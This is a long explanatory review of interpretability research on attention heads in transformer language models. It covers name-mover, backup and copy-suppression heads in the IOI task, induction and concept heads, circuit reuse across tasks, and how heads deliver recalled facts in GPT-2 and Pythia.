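Negative name movers attend to the right name, like name movers, but write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues calculated the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the two negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when its prediction is wrong.

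McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They found that it mostly corrects other components that copy too readily. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it occurred recently. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

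Their evidence comes from the weights as well as from behaviour. They fed each token in the vocabulary through the OV matrix, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then set the query to each token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token, and checked which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. When they reduced the head to these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its original effect on the model's output, measured by the divergence between probability distributions.

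On the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" at the final position, and head 10.7 then attends back to "Mary" and lowers the logit they raised. The head gets negative credit for "Mary" even though its weights contain no preference for "John". It would lower the logit of any name that the name movers copied. As with the name movers, the word comes from the prompt, and earlier heads determine which word it is.

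What head 10.7 responds to in a name mover's output remains partly uncertain. The output points towards the column for "Mary" in the unembedding matrix, but McDougall and colleagues found that this part of the signal has only a small effect, and they couldn't identify the rest.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads knocked out, they found that other heads now wrote "Mary". Head 10.7, which had lowered the logit difference, now raised it slightly. They chose the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. They acknowledged that the cutoff was arbitrary.

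In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behave much like weaker name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes "John", while head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name. In the isolated circuit, removing the three name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.11, and also removing six of the backups lowers it to 0.81.

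Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also removed the name movers, using their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise had preserved the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

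Backup heads are hard to find in an undamaged model. Gong and colleagues ranked all heads other than the name movers by several attribution methods and checked how often a backup outranked a head that isn't one. The best method that used only normal runs ranked the backup higher 66.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their own method, which scores each head by how much the effect of removing it grows once the name movers are gone, did so 94.1% of the time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces this type of problem to activation patching itself. A component's measured effect includes interactions with other components, which makes some components in the IOI circuit invisible and inflates the measured effects of others.

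The negative heads account for a good part of the recovery. When the name movers stop writing "Mary", head 10.7 has nothing to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the logit difference rises. McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and calculated how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The backups instead attend more to a name when no name mover has already copied it, and they copy whatever they attend to.

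It is tempting to picture the backups as spares that switch on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by changing the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually instead of removing it. They moved it in steps from its normal value towards its value on the same sentence with the two names exchanged, and measured each later head's contribution E to the logit difference. A spare that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten later heads in their test instead followed a straight line:

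E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 for the name movers' normal output, 0 for the midpoint between the two prompts and −1 for the exchanged names. The constant "own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the name movers. All seven slopes were negative, so each head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal for that answer weakens. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by the backup head 11.2 at −0.127. Name mover 10.0 had a slope of −0.055, so it partly backs up the two name movers in layer 9.

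On this account, the later heads always counteract the name movers, and knocking out the name movers only stops this. The figures from Gong and colleagues fit this account, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal. But the result covers only ten heads in one small model, and a few intermediate steps can't rule out every slight curve in the response. Two of the original backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, although Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the three name movers.

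They also compared the direction in which the name movers write with the later heads' weights. How closely it matched the query weights correlated at 0.82 with the size of the slope, while the key and value weights showed no such relation. So the name movers' output seems to change where later heads attend, not what they copy. When a backup head writes "Mary" after the knockout, it copies the name from the prompt, as the name movers did.

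The 5% result therefore shows that several heads can read the same word from the prompt, not that the model stores "Mary" somewhere else. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation outside the IOI task, on ordinary text and across several model sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete.

### What the MLP layers contribute

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact when they tested the circuit, but in a separate experiment they knocked these layers out one at a time. Knocking out the first made the logit difference negative, meaning that the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Knocking out any other single layer had little effect. But when they knocked out all eleven layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, about the same as when they knocked out only the first.

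McDougall and colleagues offer a reason for the first layer's importance. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and later components seem to identify a token mainly from the first MLP layer's output, which the researchers call the effective embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer, the model's average loss on web text fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

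The name movers copy a name in a form that the first MLP layer produces. That layer's weights map "Mary", like other tokens, to a representation that the later heads need to recognise or copy the name properly. The weights encode how to represent the word, but not who received the drink. Removing the layer turns the logit difference negative, and nobody has explained why. If the layer only supplied the names' identities, removing it should bring the difference close to zero.

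The later MLP layers are harder to interpret. No single one is essential, so they may be redundant, or each may contribute a little that the heads depend on. Removing eleven layers at once may also produce activations unlike any the remaining heads received in training. Wang and colleagues left the question open, but their knockouts show that the 26 heads cannot perform the task on their own.

### Other prompts and larger models

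A logit difference between two names measures only which of the two the model prefers. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a stricter test. They let GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts with its most probable words and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of prompts. Failures clustered on prompts about "the keys", where the model failed on 42 of 45 (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of prompts about the seven other objects. Across five random sets of prompts, the failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%.

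Under this scoring, any other word counts as a failure, so a prompt can fail even when "Mary" has a higher logit than "John". The circuit explains how the model chooses between the names, but not why the object affects whether it continues with a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a layer 8 feature that responds to cryptographic keys, since it was active on almost all of the failed "keys" prompts and on few others. When they removed it, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

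The circuit also describes only one small model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with large direct effects, but not all of these attended to the two names. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, McDougall and colleagues found that individual heads made much smaller direct contributions and no longer divided into positive and negative groups. They concluded that these models perform the task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly back to the right name.

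## Copying heads that work on any content

Most of the name movers in GPT-2 small also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they are not specialised in names. Researchers call a head that does this an induction head. Elhage and colleagues described the first ones in 2021, in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Induction heads are especially useful for separating copying from storage, because an experimenter can make up an answer that the model has not stored.

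### How an induction head finds the next token

Suppose that a text mentions "Dr Moss" and later reaches the word "Dr" again, and that each word is a single token. An induction head raises the logit of "Moss" with the help of an earlier head:

1. At the position of "Moss", a previous token head attends to the position just before and writes a copy of the token it finds there. This marks "Moss" as the word that came after "Dr".
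2. At the second "Dr", the induction head compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at "Moss" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Moss" to the current position in a form that raises the logit of "Moss".

In the simplest version of this mechanism, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace to the weights of small models, the attention score that position i gives to position j is

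score(i, j) = e(tᵢ) · W_QK · m(tⱼ₋₁)ᵀ

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, e(t) is the vector for a token t, and m(t) is the mark that the previous token head writes for it. The score is high when tᵢ and tⱼ₋₁ are the same token. The formula does not include the token at position j, which the head will copy. So "Dr" determines where the head attends, "Moss" determines what it writes, and neither matrix needs an entry that links the two.

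A single attention layer can't do this. A head computes its scores from the vectors at the two positions, and the vectors at "Moss" and at the second "Dr" have nothing in common until an earlier head writes the mark. Two layers are enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers learned to match items with the labels they had earlier in the prompt.

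Direct logit attribution credits only the induction head, since the previous token head writes at an earlier position.

GPT-2 also seems to use a second mechanism that relies on its position vectors. An earlier head attends from the second "Dr" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Here too, the token that the induction head copies doesn't affect where it attends.

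### Why researchers test with random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). To measure prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and show the model this sequence four times in a row. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats.

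With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ sequences of this length, so the test sequence almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text. The model may have seen some of its pairs of neighbouring tokens, but a stored table of pairs wouldn't help, because the experimenter draws each next token at random. If "seven" follows "lamp" in one sequence and "river" follows it in the next, a head that raises the correct token's logit both times can't be getting the answer from its weights, which are the same in both runs.

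Testing on random text also rules out a cruder kind of copying. Some heads attend to any earlier word that would fit well after the current one, even if the two have never occurred together in the prompt. These heads can look like induction heads on ordinary prose, but not on a random sequence, where no word fits better than another.

Researchers still use this test. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a method for splitting weight matrices into smaller components, looks for induction components by giving the model 60 random tokens followed by the same 60 again. An induction component should be active only in the second copy. A component that responds to particular tokens would be active in both copies, because both contain the same tokens.

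Models depend heavily on induction heads when they have to learn a sequence from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

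In a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis and others at Redwood Research replaced the learned attention scores in two-layer models with scores set by simple rules. They then measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head these rules recovered. For the previous token head, attending exactly one position back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match on the last two tokens added another 10 points. This rule contains no information about particular tokens, so most of the induction head's attention doesn't depend on such information. The remaining quarter may include preferences for some tokens over others.

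A head can also copy any content, but only in certain contexts. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on character sequences with statistics taken from Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor, picked at random for that sequence. Once a trigger had occurred, the models predicted its later successors with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

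When the trigger characters were the same throughout training, for example "a" and "t", the induction head was active only for those characters, but when they changed from sequence to sequence, it was active for every repeated character. Bietti and colleagues take the first result as a sign of a memory in the attention layer. The head trained on fixed triggers had stored which characters to respond to, but it could not have stored what followed them, since this changed with every sequence. A test in which every token is random would identify such a head, because it would ignore most of the repetitions.

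### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Some heads that pass the random-token test also behave in ways that look much less like copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that attends from a sentence to the matching words in its translation. Another works on lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

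To translate, a model must store the link between the English word and the French one somewhere in its weights. The random-token test can't show which weights store it. The translation head scored 0.85 out of 1 for prefix matching but only 0.20 out of 1 for copying. On real translations, it often attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of that word's translation. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the head's output further.

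*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this guess. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, a model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token head attends to whichever piece comes next, while a concept head attends to the last piece, where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word.

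To find the concept heads, the researchers put a name or phrase of several tokens after a string of random tokens, then began the string again. They saved each head's output at the last random token, just before the phrase would repeat. They patched this output into a run in which the first half of the prompt contained unrelated tokens, and measured the probability of the phrase's second token. For example, if a word begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", a head whose output makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w" is probably carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they replaced the phrase with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. Across four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top on both measures.

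The two groups also mattered for different tasks. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a parallel list, and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages. Replacing the concept heads' outputs made the model worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token heads' outputs were replaced instead, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. The model could copy English words in both cases, because either group can do it. The separation was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

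With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would normally have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression intended to do the same thing.

A patching experiment shows that concept heads carry a word's meaning rather than the word in a particular language. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and saved the outputs of the 80 highest-ranked concept heads. They inserted these outputs into a run on a prompt that asks for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had carried the Italian word itself, the answer should have been in Italian. Other components supplied the word in the second prompt's target language.

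Another group, function vector heads, carries information about the task. When the researchers patched these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but answered in English. So translating even one word can depend on one set of heads for the meaning and another for the output language. The vocabulary of each language has to come from elsewhere in the weights.

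A follow-up study looked at the concept heads' weights directly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and called the sum L. They then tested analogies between words, such as

L · Athens − L · Greece + L · China ≈ L · Beijing

where each name stands for the vector that the model computes for that word. The right word was the nearest match in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the same arithmetic without L. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

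The concept heads could pass this test without storing any capitals. The researchers apply L separately to the vectors of all four words, which already contain whatever earlier layers have added about each place, so L never turns "China" into "Beijing". L seems to act as a filter that keeps meaning and discards spelling. The weights therefore hold information about how the model represents meaning in addition to a copying rule, but not a list of facts.

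### The same movers in another task

If mover heads contain a general copying rule, they should be useful in tasks without names. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 medium. They first found counterparts of the IOI circuit's components, then examined the Colored Objects task. A prompt might contain one solved example, followed by a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the pencil's colour.

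The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, or 78%. The shared heads include the most important mover heads, which copy names in one task and colours in the other. The exact percentage depends on the researchers' cutoff for counting a head as important.

The two tasks use different heads to determine what the mover heads copy. In the IOI task, inhibition heads direct the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the question to the final position, which directs the movers towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

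Without intervention, GPT-2 medium always answers this task with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike and slightly harm the result. To make these heads behave as they do in the IOI task, Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

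The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where these heads should attend, so 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do by itself. The effect on the movers is more informative. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers gave less attention to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right one roughly tripled. They could already copy the right colour but had lacked a clear signal about which one to copy. The negative mover contributes to the improvement differently, by lowering the wrong colours' logits directly.

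### Small models without MLP layers

The IOI heads in GPT-2 small depend on MLP layers, especially the first. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) shows that the task itself doesn't require MLP layers by training tiny models without any on a symbolic version of it. Each prompt gives two different names, repeats one and ends with a marker. The model must then produce the name that occurred only once.

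A model with one attention layer and one head failed. It attended about equally to both names, copied both and gave each a probability of about 0.5. A single layer with two heads got every prompt right, although it had the same number of parameters. The first head writes roughly the sum of the two name vectors, and the second writes roughly their difference. If c is the vector for the correct name and w the vector for the wrong one, then

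(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c

and the wrong name cancels out. The real heads only approximate this, since the second also writes some of the sum. This is a different method from the one in GPT-2 small, where earlier heads direct the attention of later ones. A model with two layers of one head each did use such a chain. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from what the second layer's queries could read, accuracy fell by about 100%.

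These models show that attention alone can select and copy a name, but they are weak evidence that the heads would work on any content. The vocabulary has only six names, which allow 60 prompts, and the models were trained on all 60. Storing the answers takes about 155 bits (60 · log₂ 6), and the attention matrices have 256 weights, so their size doesn't rule out that the model memorised some of the answers. Adhikari's analysis of the weights is better evidence than the perfect score, because it found that the first head's OV matrix raises the logits of the tokens it reads. Testing generality would require leaving some pairs of names out of training and checking whether the model still handled them.

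### What a copying head does store

It would be too strong to say that a head that can copy anything stores nothing, because the weights must contain the procedure for matching and copying. Bietti and colleagues make this objection precise by treating weight matrices as memories. If the vectors for different tokens are nearly orthogonal, a matrix can store pairs of vectors as a sum of products, and multiplying it by the first vector of a pair returns approximately the second. In a simplified form, an induction head's two matrices are then

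W_QK = Σₐ e(a)ᵀ · m(a)

W_OV = Σ_b e(b)ᵀ · u(b)

where u(b) is the vector that raises the logit of token b, and each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In this sense the head stores one association per token in each matrix. But every association links a token to another representation of the same token. A table of which token follows which would have the form

W_table = Σₐ Σ_b α(a, b) · e(a)ᵀ · u(b)

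with a separate strength α for every pair. For the 65 characters in the experiment by Bietti and colleagues, the induction head needs 130 associations, while the table has room for 4,225. Their models need both kinds of memory, because most characters follow the usual statistics of Shakespeare and only the triggers change from one sequence to the next. In the simplified model that they analyse, the usual statistics plausibly sit in the feed-forward layer, while the heads handle the changing pairs.

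The objection is therefore right that copying heads store something, but they aren't the source of the answer. When the head predicts "Moss" after "Dr", its weights let it recognise "Dr" and reproduce "Moss", but the link between the two comes only from the prompt.

"Any content" also needs qualifying because induction heads, like name movers, depend on token representations that earlier parts of the model learned in training. Feucht and colleagues took their random tokens from shuffled documents to avoid tokens that rarely appeared in training and might distort the results.

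Another problem is that the random-token test shows what a head can do but not everything it does. Olsson and colleagues note that heads meet their definition to varying degrees and that some may specialise in certain kinds of tokens. Their scores are averages over random tokens, so a head could have a few entries in its OV matrix that turn one particular token into another and still score well.

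An experimenter can change the prompt to find out where the answer comes from on ordinary text. Suppose an earlier sentence wrongly says the capital of France is "Lyon". If the head raises the logit of "Lyon" when the phrase "the capital of France is" comes up again, it is copying from the prompt. If no earlier sentence names a capital and the head still raises the logit of "Paris", the link between France and Paris must be stored in the model's weights, though not necessarily in the head's own.

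## Factual recall: heads that deliver what earlier layers wrote

A model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has to get the answer from its weights, because the word isn't in the prompt. Geva and colleagues proposed an explanation that later studies have tested and revised. In their account, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. Heads in later layers then take the requested fact from the subject's vector and write it at the last position, a step called attribute extraction.

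They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts of this kind, all of which it completed correctly.

### When information about the subject moves

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the last position. This method cuts the connection between two positions in chosen layers by setting their attention score to minus infinity in every head. The softmax turns this score into a weight of zero and divides the attention among the remaining positions. They blocked 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise pass in the next.

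Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation before the subject. This order held whether the prompt began with the subject or mentioned it later.

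Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject. The first token often belongs to the subject, and blocking attention to it harms these models' predictions whatever the token is. When the first token was left visible, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%, with the peaks in the same layers as before.

Most of the subject information that the prediction depends on passes through the subject's last token. GPT-2 XL usually still made the same prediction when the prompt's last position could attend to that token but not to the rest of the subject. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if the only subject token it could attend to was a different one. The last token is the only one in the subject that can attend to all the others, so the model can combine the parts of a name there.

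Attention knockout can't tell us whether the last position receives the subject's name or the finished answer.

### What early layers add to the subject

Geva and colleagues therefore looked at the subject's vector before the transfer. They multiplied it by the unembedding matrix at each layer, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. They call this share the attributes rate. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

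The attributes rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these words must come from the layers in between. To find out which layers, the researchers zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the subject's last token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

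As with any ablation, the 88% figure shows that the model needs the early MLP layers, but not that they store all the missing facts, since later layers may need the early output to recognise the subject at all. The attributes rate is also a loose measure of knowledge, because it counts "suit" and "comics" as attributes of Iron Man. Multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix only approximates what the vector contains, especially in early layers.

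### What attention writes at the last position

If the transfer delivers the answer itself, the answer should be detectable in the attention layers' outputs. Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In GPT-J, the rates were 76.7% for attention layers and 41% for MLP layers.

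These percentages measure only delivery, not what early MLP layers write at the subject's position. They also cover whole attention layers, each with many heads, so they don't show that a single head delivered the answer.

What the heads extract depends on which positions they can attend to. The attention layers' extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject. The rate was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token.

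Another experiment tested whether the heads need the enriched version of the subject. The researchers took the subject's vectors from an early stage, such as the embeddings or the output of layer 5, and fed them to later attention layers. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early vectors for the other words lowered it less, which suggests that the model finishes processing those words sooner. Extraction didn't stop completely, so some heads may recognise a barely processed subject and supply the fact themselves.

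The answer also ranks much higher after the heads have acted. When the subject's vector was projected onto a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens at the moment of extraction, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the attention layer's output. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention does more than pass the answer along unchanged.

The OV matrix may only translate "owned by Apple", which earlier layers wrote, into the token "Apple". Or it may itself store the link between Beats Music and Apple. The researchers found some links of this kind in the weights of heads.

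Another way to examine a head's output is to find other inputs that produce nearly the same output. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) trained a second model to generate such inputs. The output encodes whatever these inputs have in common. For some upper heads of GPT-2 XL, the inputs had high-level knowledge about the subject in common, and they could sometimes be used to predict when the model would answer wrongly. This is consistent with the heads carrying facts, but it doesn't show which weights the facts came from.

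*Beyond Importance* (2026) separated the effects of subject and relation in GPT-2 small by swapping a layer's output between prompts. For the attention heads of layer 9, the paper's sensitivity measure was 0.067 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation. It fell to 0.014 when they shared a subject, but hardly changed when they shared a relation. So these heads' output depends mostly on the subject.

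The first MLP layer showed the opposite pattern. Its sensitivity fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. Early MLP layers therefore do more than look up facts about subjects. Direct logit attribution ranked the first MLP layer 11th among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers, while the swapping measure ranked it first.

### How one model recalls an athlete's sport

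Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced one type of fact in more detail in 2023. They asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Athletes are a useful test because one word of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. To get from "Michael Jordan" to basketball, the model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan".

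The team used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a prompt about an athlete from another sport. Only a few heads mattered much, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 16.20 (head 20 of layer 16).

The next five heads depend partly on head 16.20, which is active at the last token of the name as well as at the last position of the prompt. At the name, it writes the sport back into the vector, and the other five heads read it from there. Much of what direct attribution credits to those five had therefore already passed through head 16.20.

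To test what head 16.20 does, the researchers discarded everything in the model from layer 16 onwards and scored the three sports directly from the vector at the name:

score(sport) = x · W_OV · u_sport

Here x is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name, W_OV is the head's OV matrix, and u_sport is the unembedding vector for the sport. The sport with the highest score was correct for 98% of the athletes, compared with 100% for the full model on this selected set.

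The same formula can also show when the sport becomes available. After layer 1, a linear map can recover little about the sport from the vector at the name. When the team applied the formula at layer 6, it was right about 90% of the time, and it improved little after layer 8. The head's weights are the same in every test, so the improvement must come from what the layers in between add to the vector.

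The team then replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with averages, which lowered accuracy only slightly. They propose that the embedding and layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the name at its last token, and that the MLP layers from 2 to 6 look up the sport. A simplified model with only these steps and the formula for head 16.20 was right 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding further MLP layers raised its accuracy to as much as 94%.

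The lookup doesn't depend on the question. When the researchers ran the model on the names alone, they could still read the sport from the resulting vectors with little loss of accuracy.

Head 16.20 gets the most credit for recalling an athlete's sport, but the model stores most of that fact elsewhere. The MLP layers link a particular name to a sport. The head's OV matrix converts a representation of "plays basketball" into the token "basketball" in the same way for every basketball player.

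The result covers three sports in one model, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that every fact works this way. The selection of athletes may also have introduced some bias. They point out that if the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, it would be right for about 333, and these would look like known facts. To limit this, they kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

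### Several contributions to one answer

A prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" gives two clues to the answer. It is something associated with the Colosseum, and it is a country. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B combines such clues, using 106 prompts about ten relations. They extended direct logit attribution so that it splits a head's credit by the token the head reads from. In the notation used earlier, the part of a head's credit for token w that comes from source position j is

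credit(j, w) = (aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV / σ) · (γ ⊙ u_w)

and these parts add up to the head's whole credit. Chughtai and colleagues compared the credit from the subject's tokens with the credit from the relation's tokens, averaged over prompts with the same relation. If the credit from the subject was more than ten times as large, they called the head a subject head. If the credit from the relation was more than ten times as large, they called it a relation head. They called the rest mixed heads, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

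Subject heads deliver facts about the subject whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. At least one subject head still significantly promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Head 22.17 is a subject head that promotes "basketball" for Jordan but doesn't promote other sports for other athletes. Head 16.20, from the athlete study, is also a subject head for sports.

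Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right kind. For a question about which country a landmark is in, they raise the logits of many countries by similar amounts, whatever the landmark. To check that these heads don't depend on the subject, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. The swap did not reduce performance on average, although for countries it slightly reduced the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the logits of many countries or many sports without favouring the right one.

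Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens contributed 1.08 to head 22.15's score for "games" and 1.03 to its score for "basketball". The subject tokens added 0.40 for "basketball" but less for "games", so the head's total was higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures measure the logit relative to the average over the vocabulary and leave out several components that lowered it. More than half of the credit for "Italy" therefore goes to relation heads and MLP layers, which would raise "Spain" by a similar amount. They help the model answer with a country, but they don't deliver the fact about the Colosseum. Their contributions would largely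 cancel out in a study that measured the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain".

The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the model's loss on the right answer increased. The table gives the results for four of the relations.

| Relation | Loss before removal | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
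|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The 17% for sports is compatible with the importance of head 16.20 in the athlete study, partly because seven of the ten heads with the most credit for sports are mixed heads, which also carry information about the athlete. The measures also differ. The athlete study compared sports with one another, whereas the loss also rises when the model becomes less likely to name a sport at all.

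Chughtai and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues about how the model selects the requested fact. Geva and colleagues describe the last position as a query that picks out the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that work like this, all for facts about countries. Head 17.2, for example, attends more to the subject when the requested fact is a country or a city.

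In their account, the model selects the answer mostly by adding contributions from different components. Some components raise the scores of "Italy", "Rome" and other words linked to the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" gets both contributions. The model's three highest-ranked tokens for this prompt were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome".

They compare this to a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" has a fixed score of 1.5. "Yes" scores higher than "no" only if the number passes both tests, so neither circuit has to test for divisibility by 6 itself.

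Splitting credit by source token shows where a head read information, but not where that information originated. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, head 26.6 attended only to the relation words, "plays the sport of", yet it promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked those words from attending to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. In the normal run, earlier heads had evidently carried information about the athlete to those words, where head 26.6 read it.

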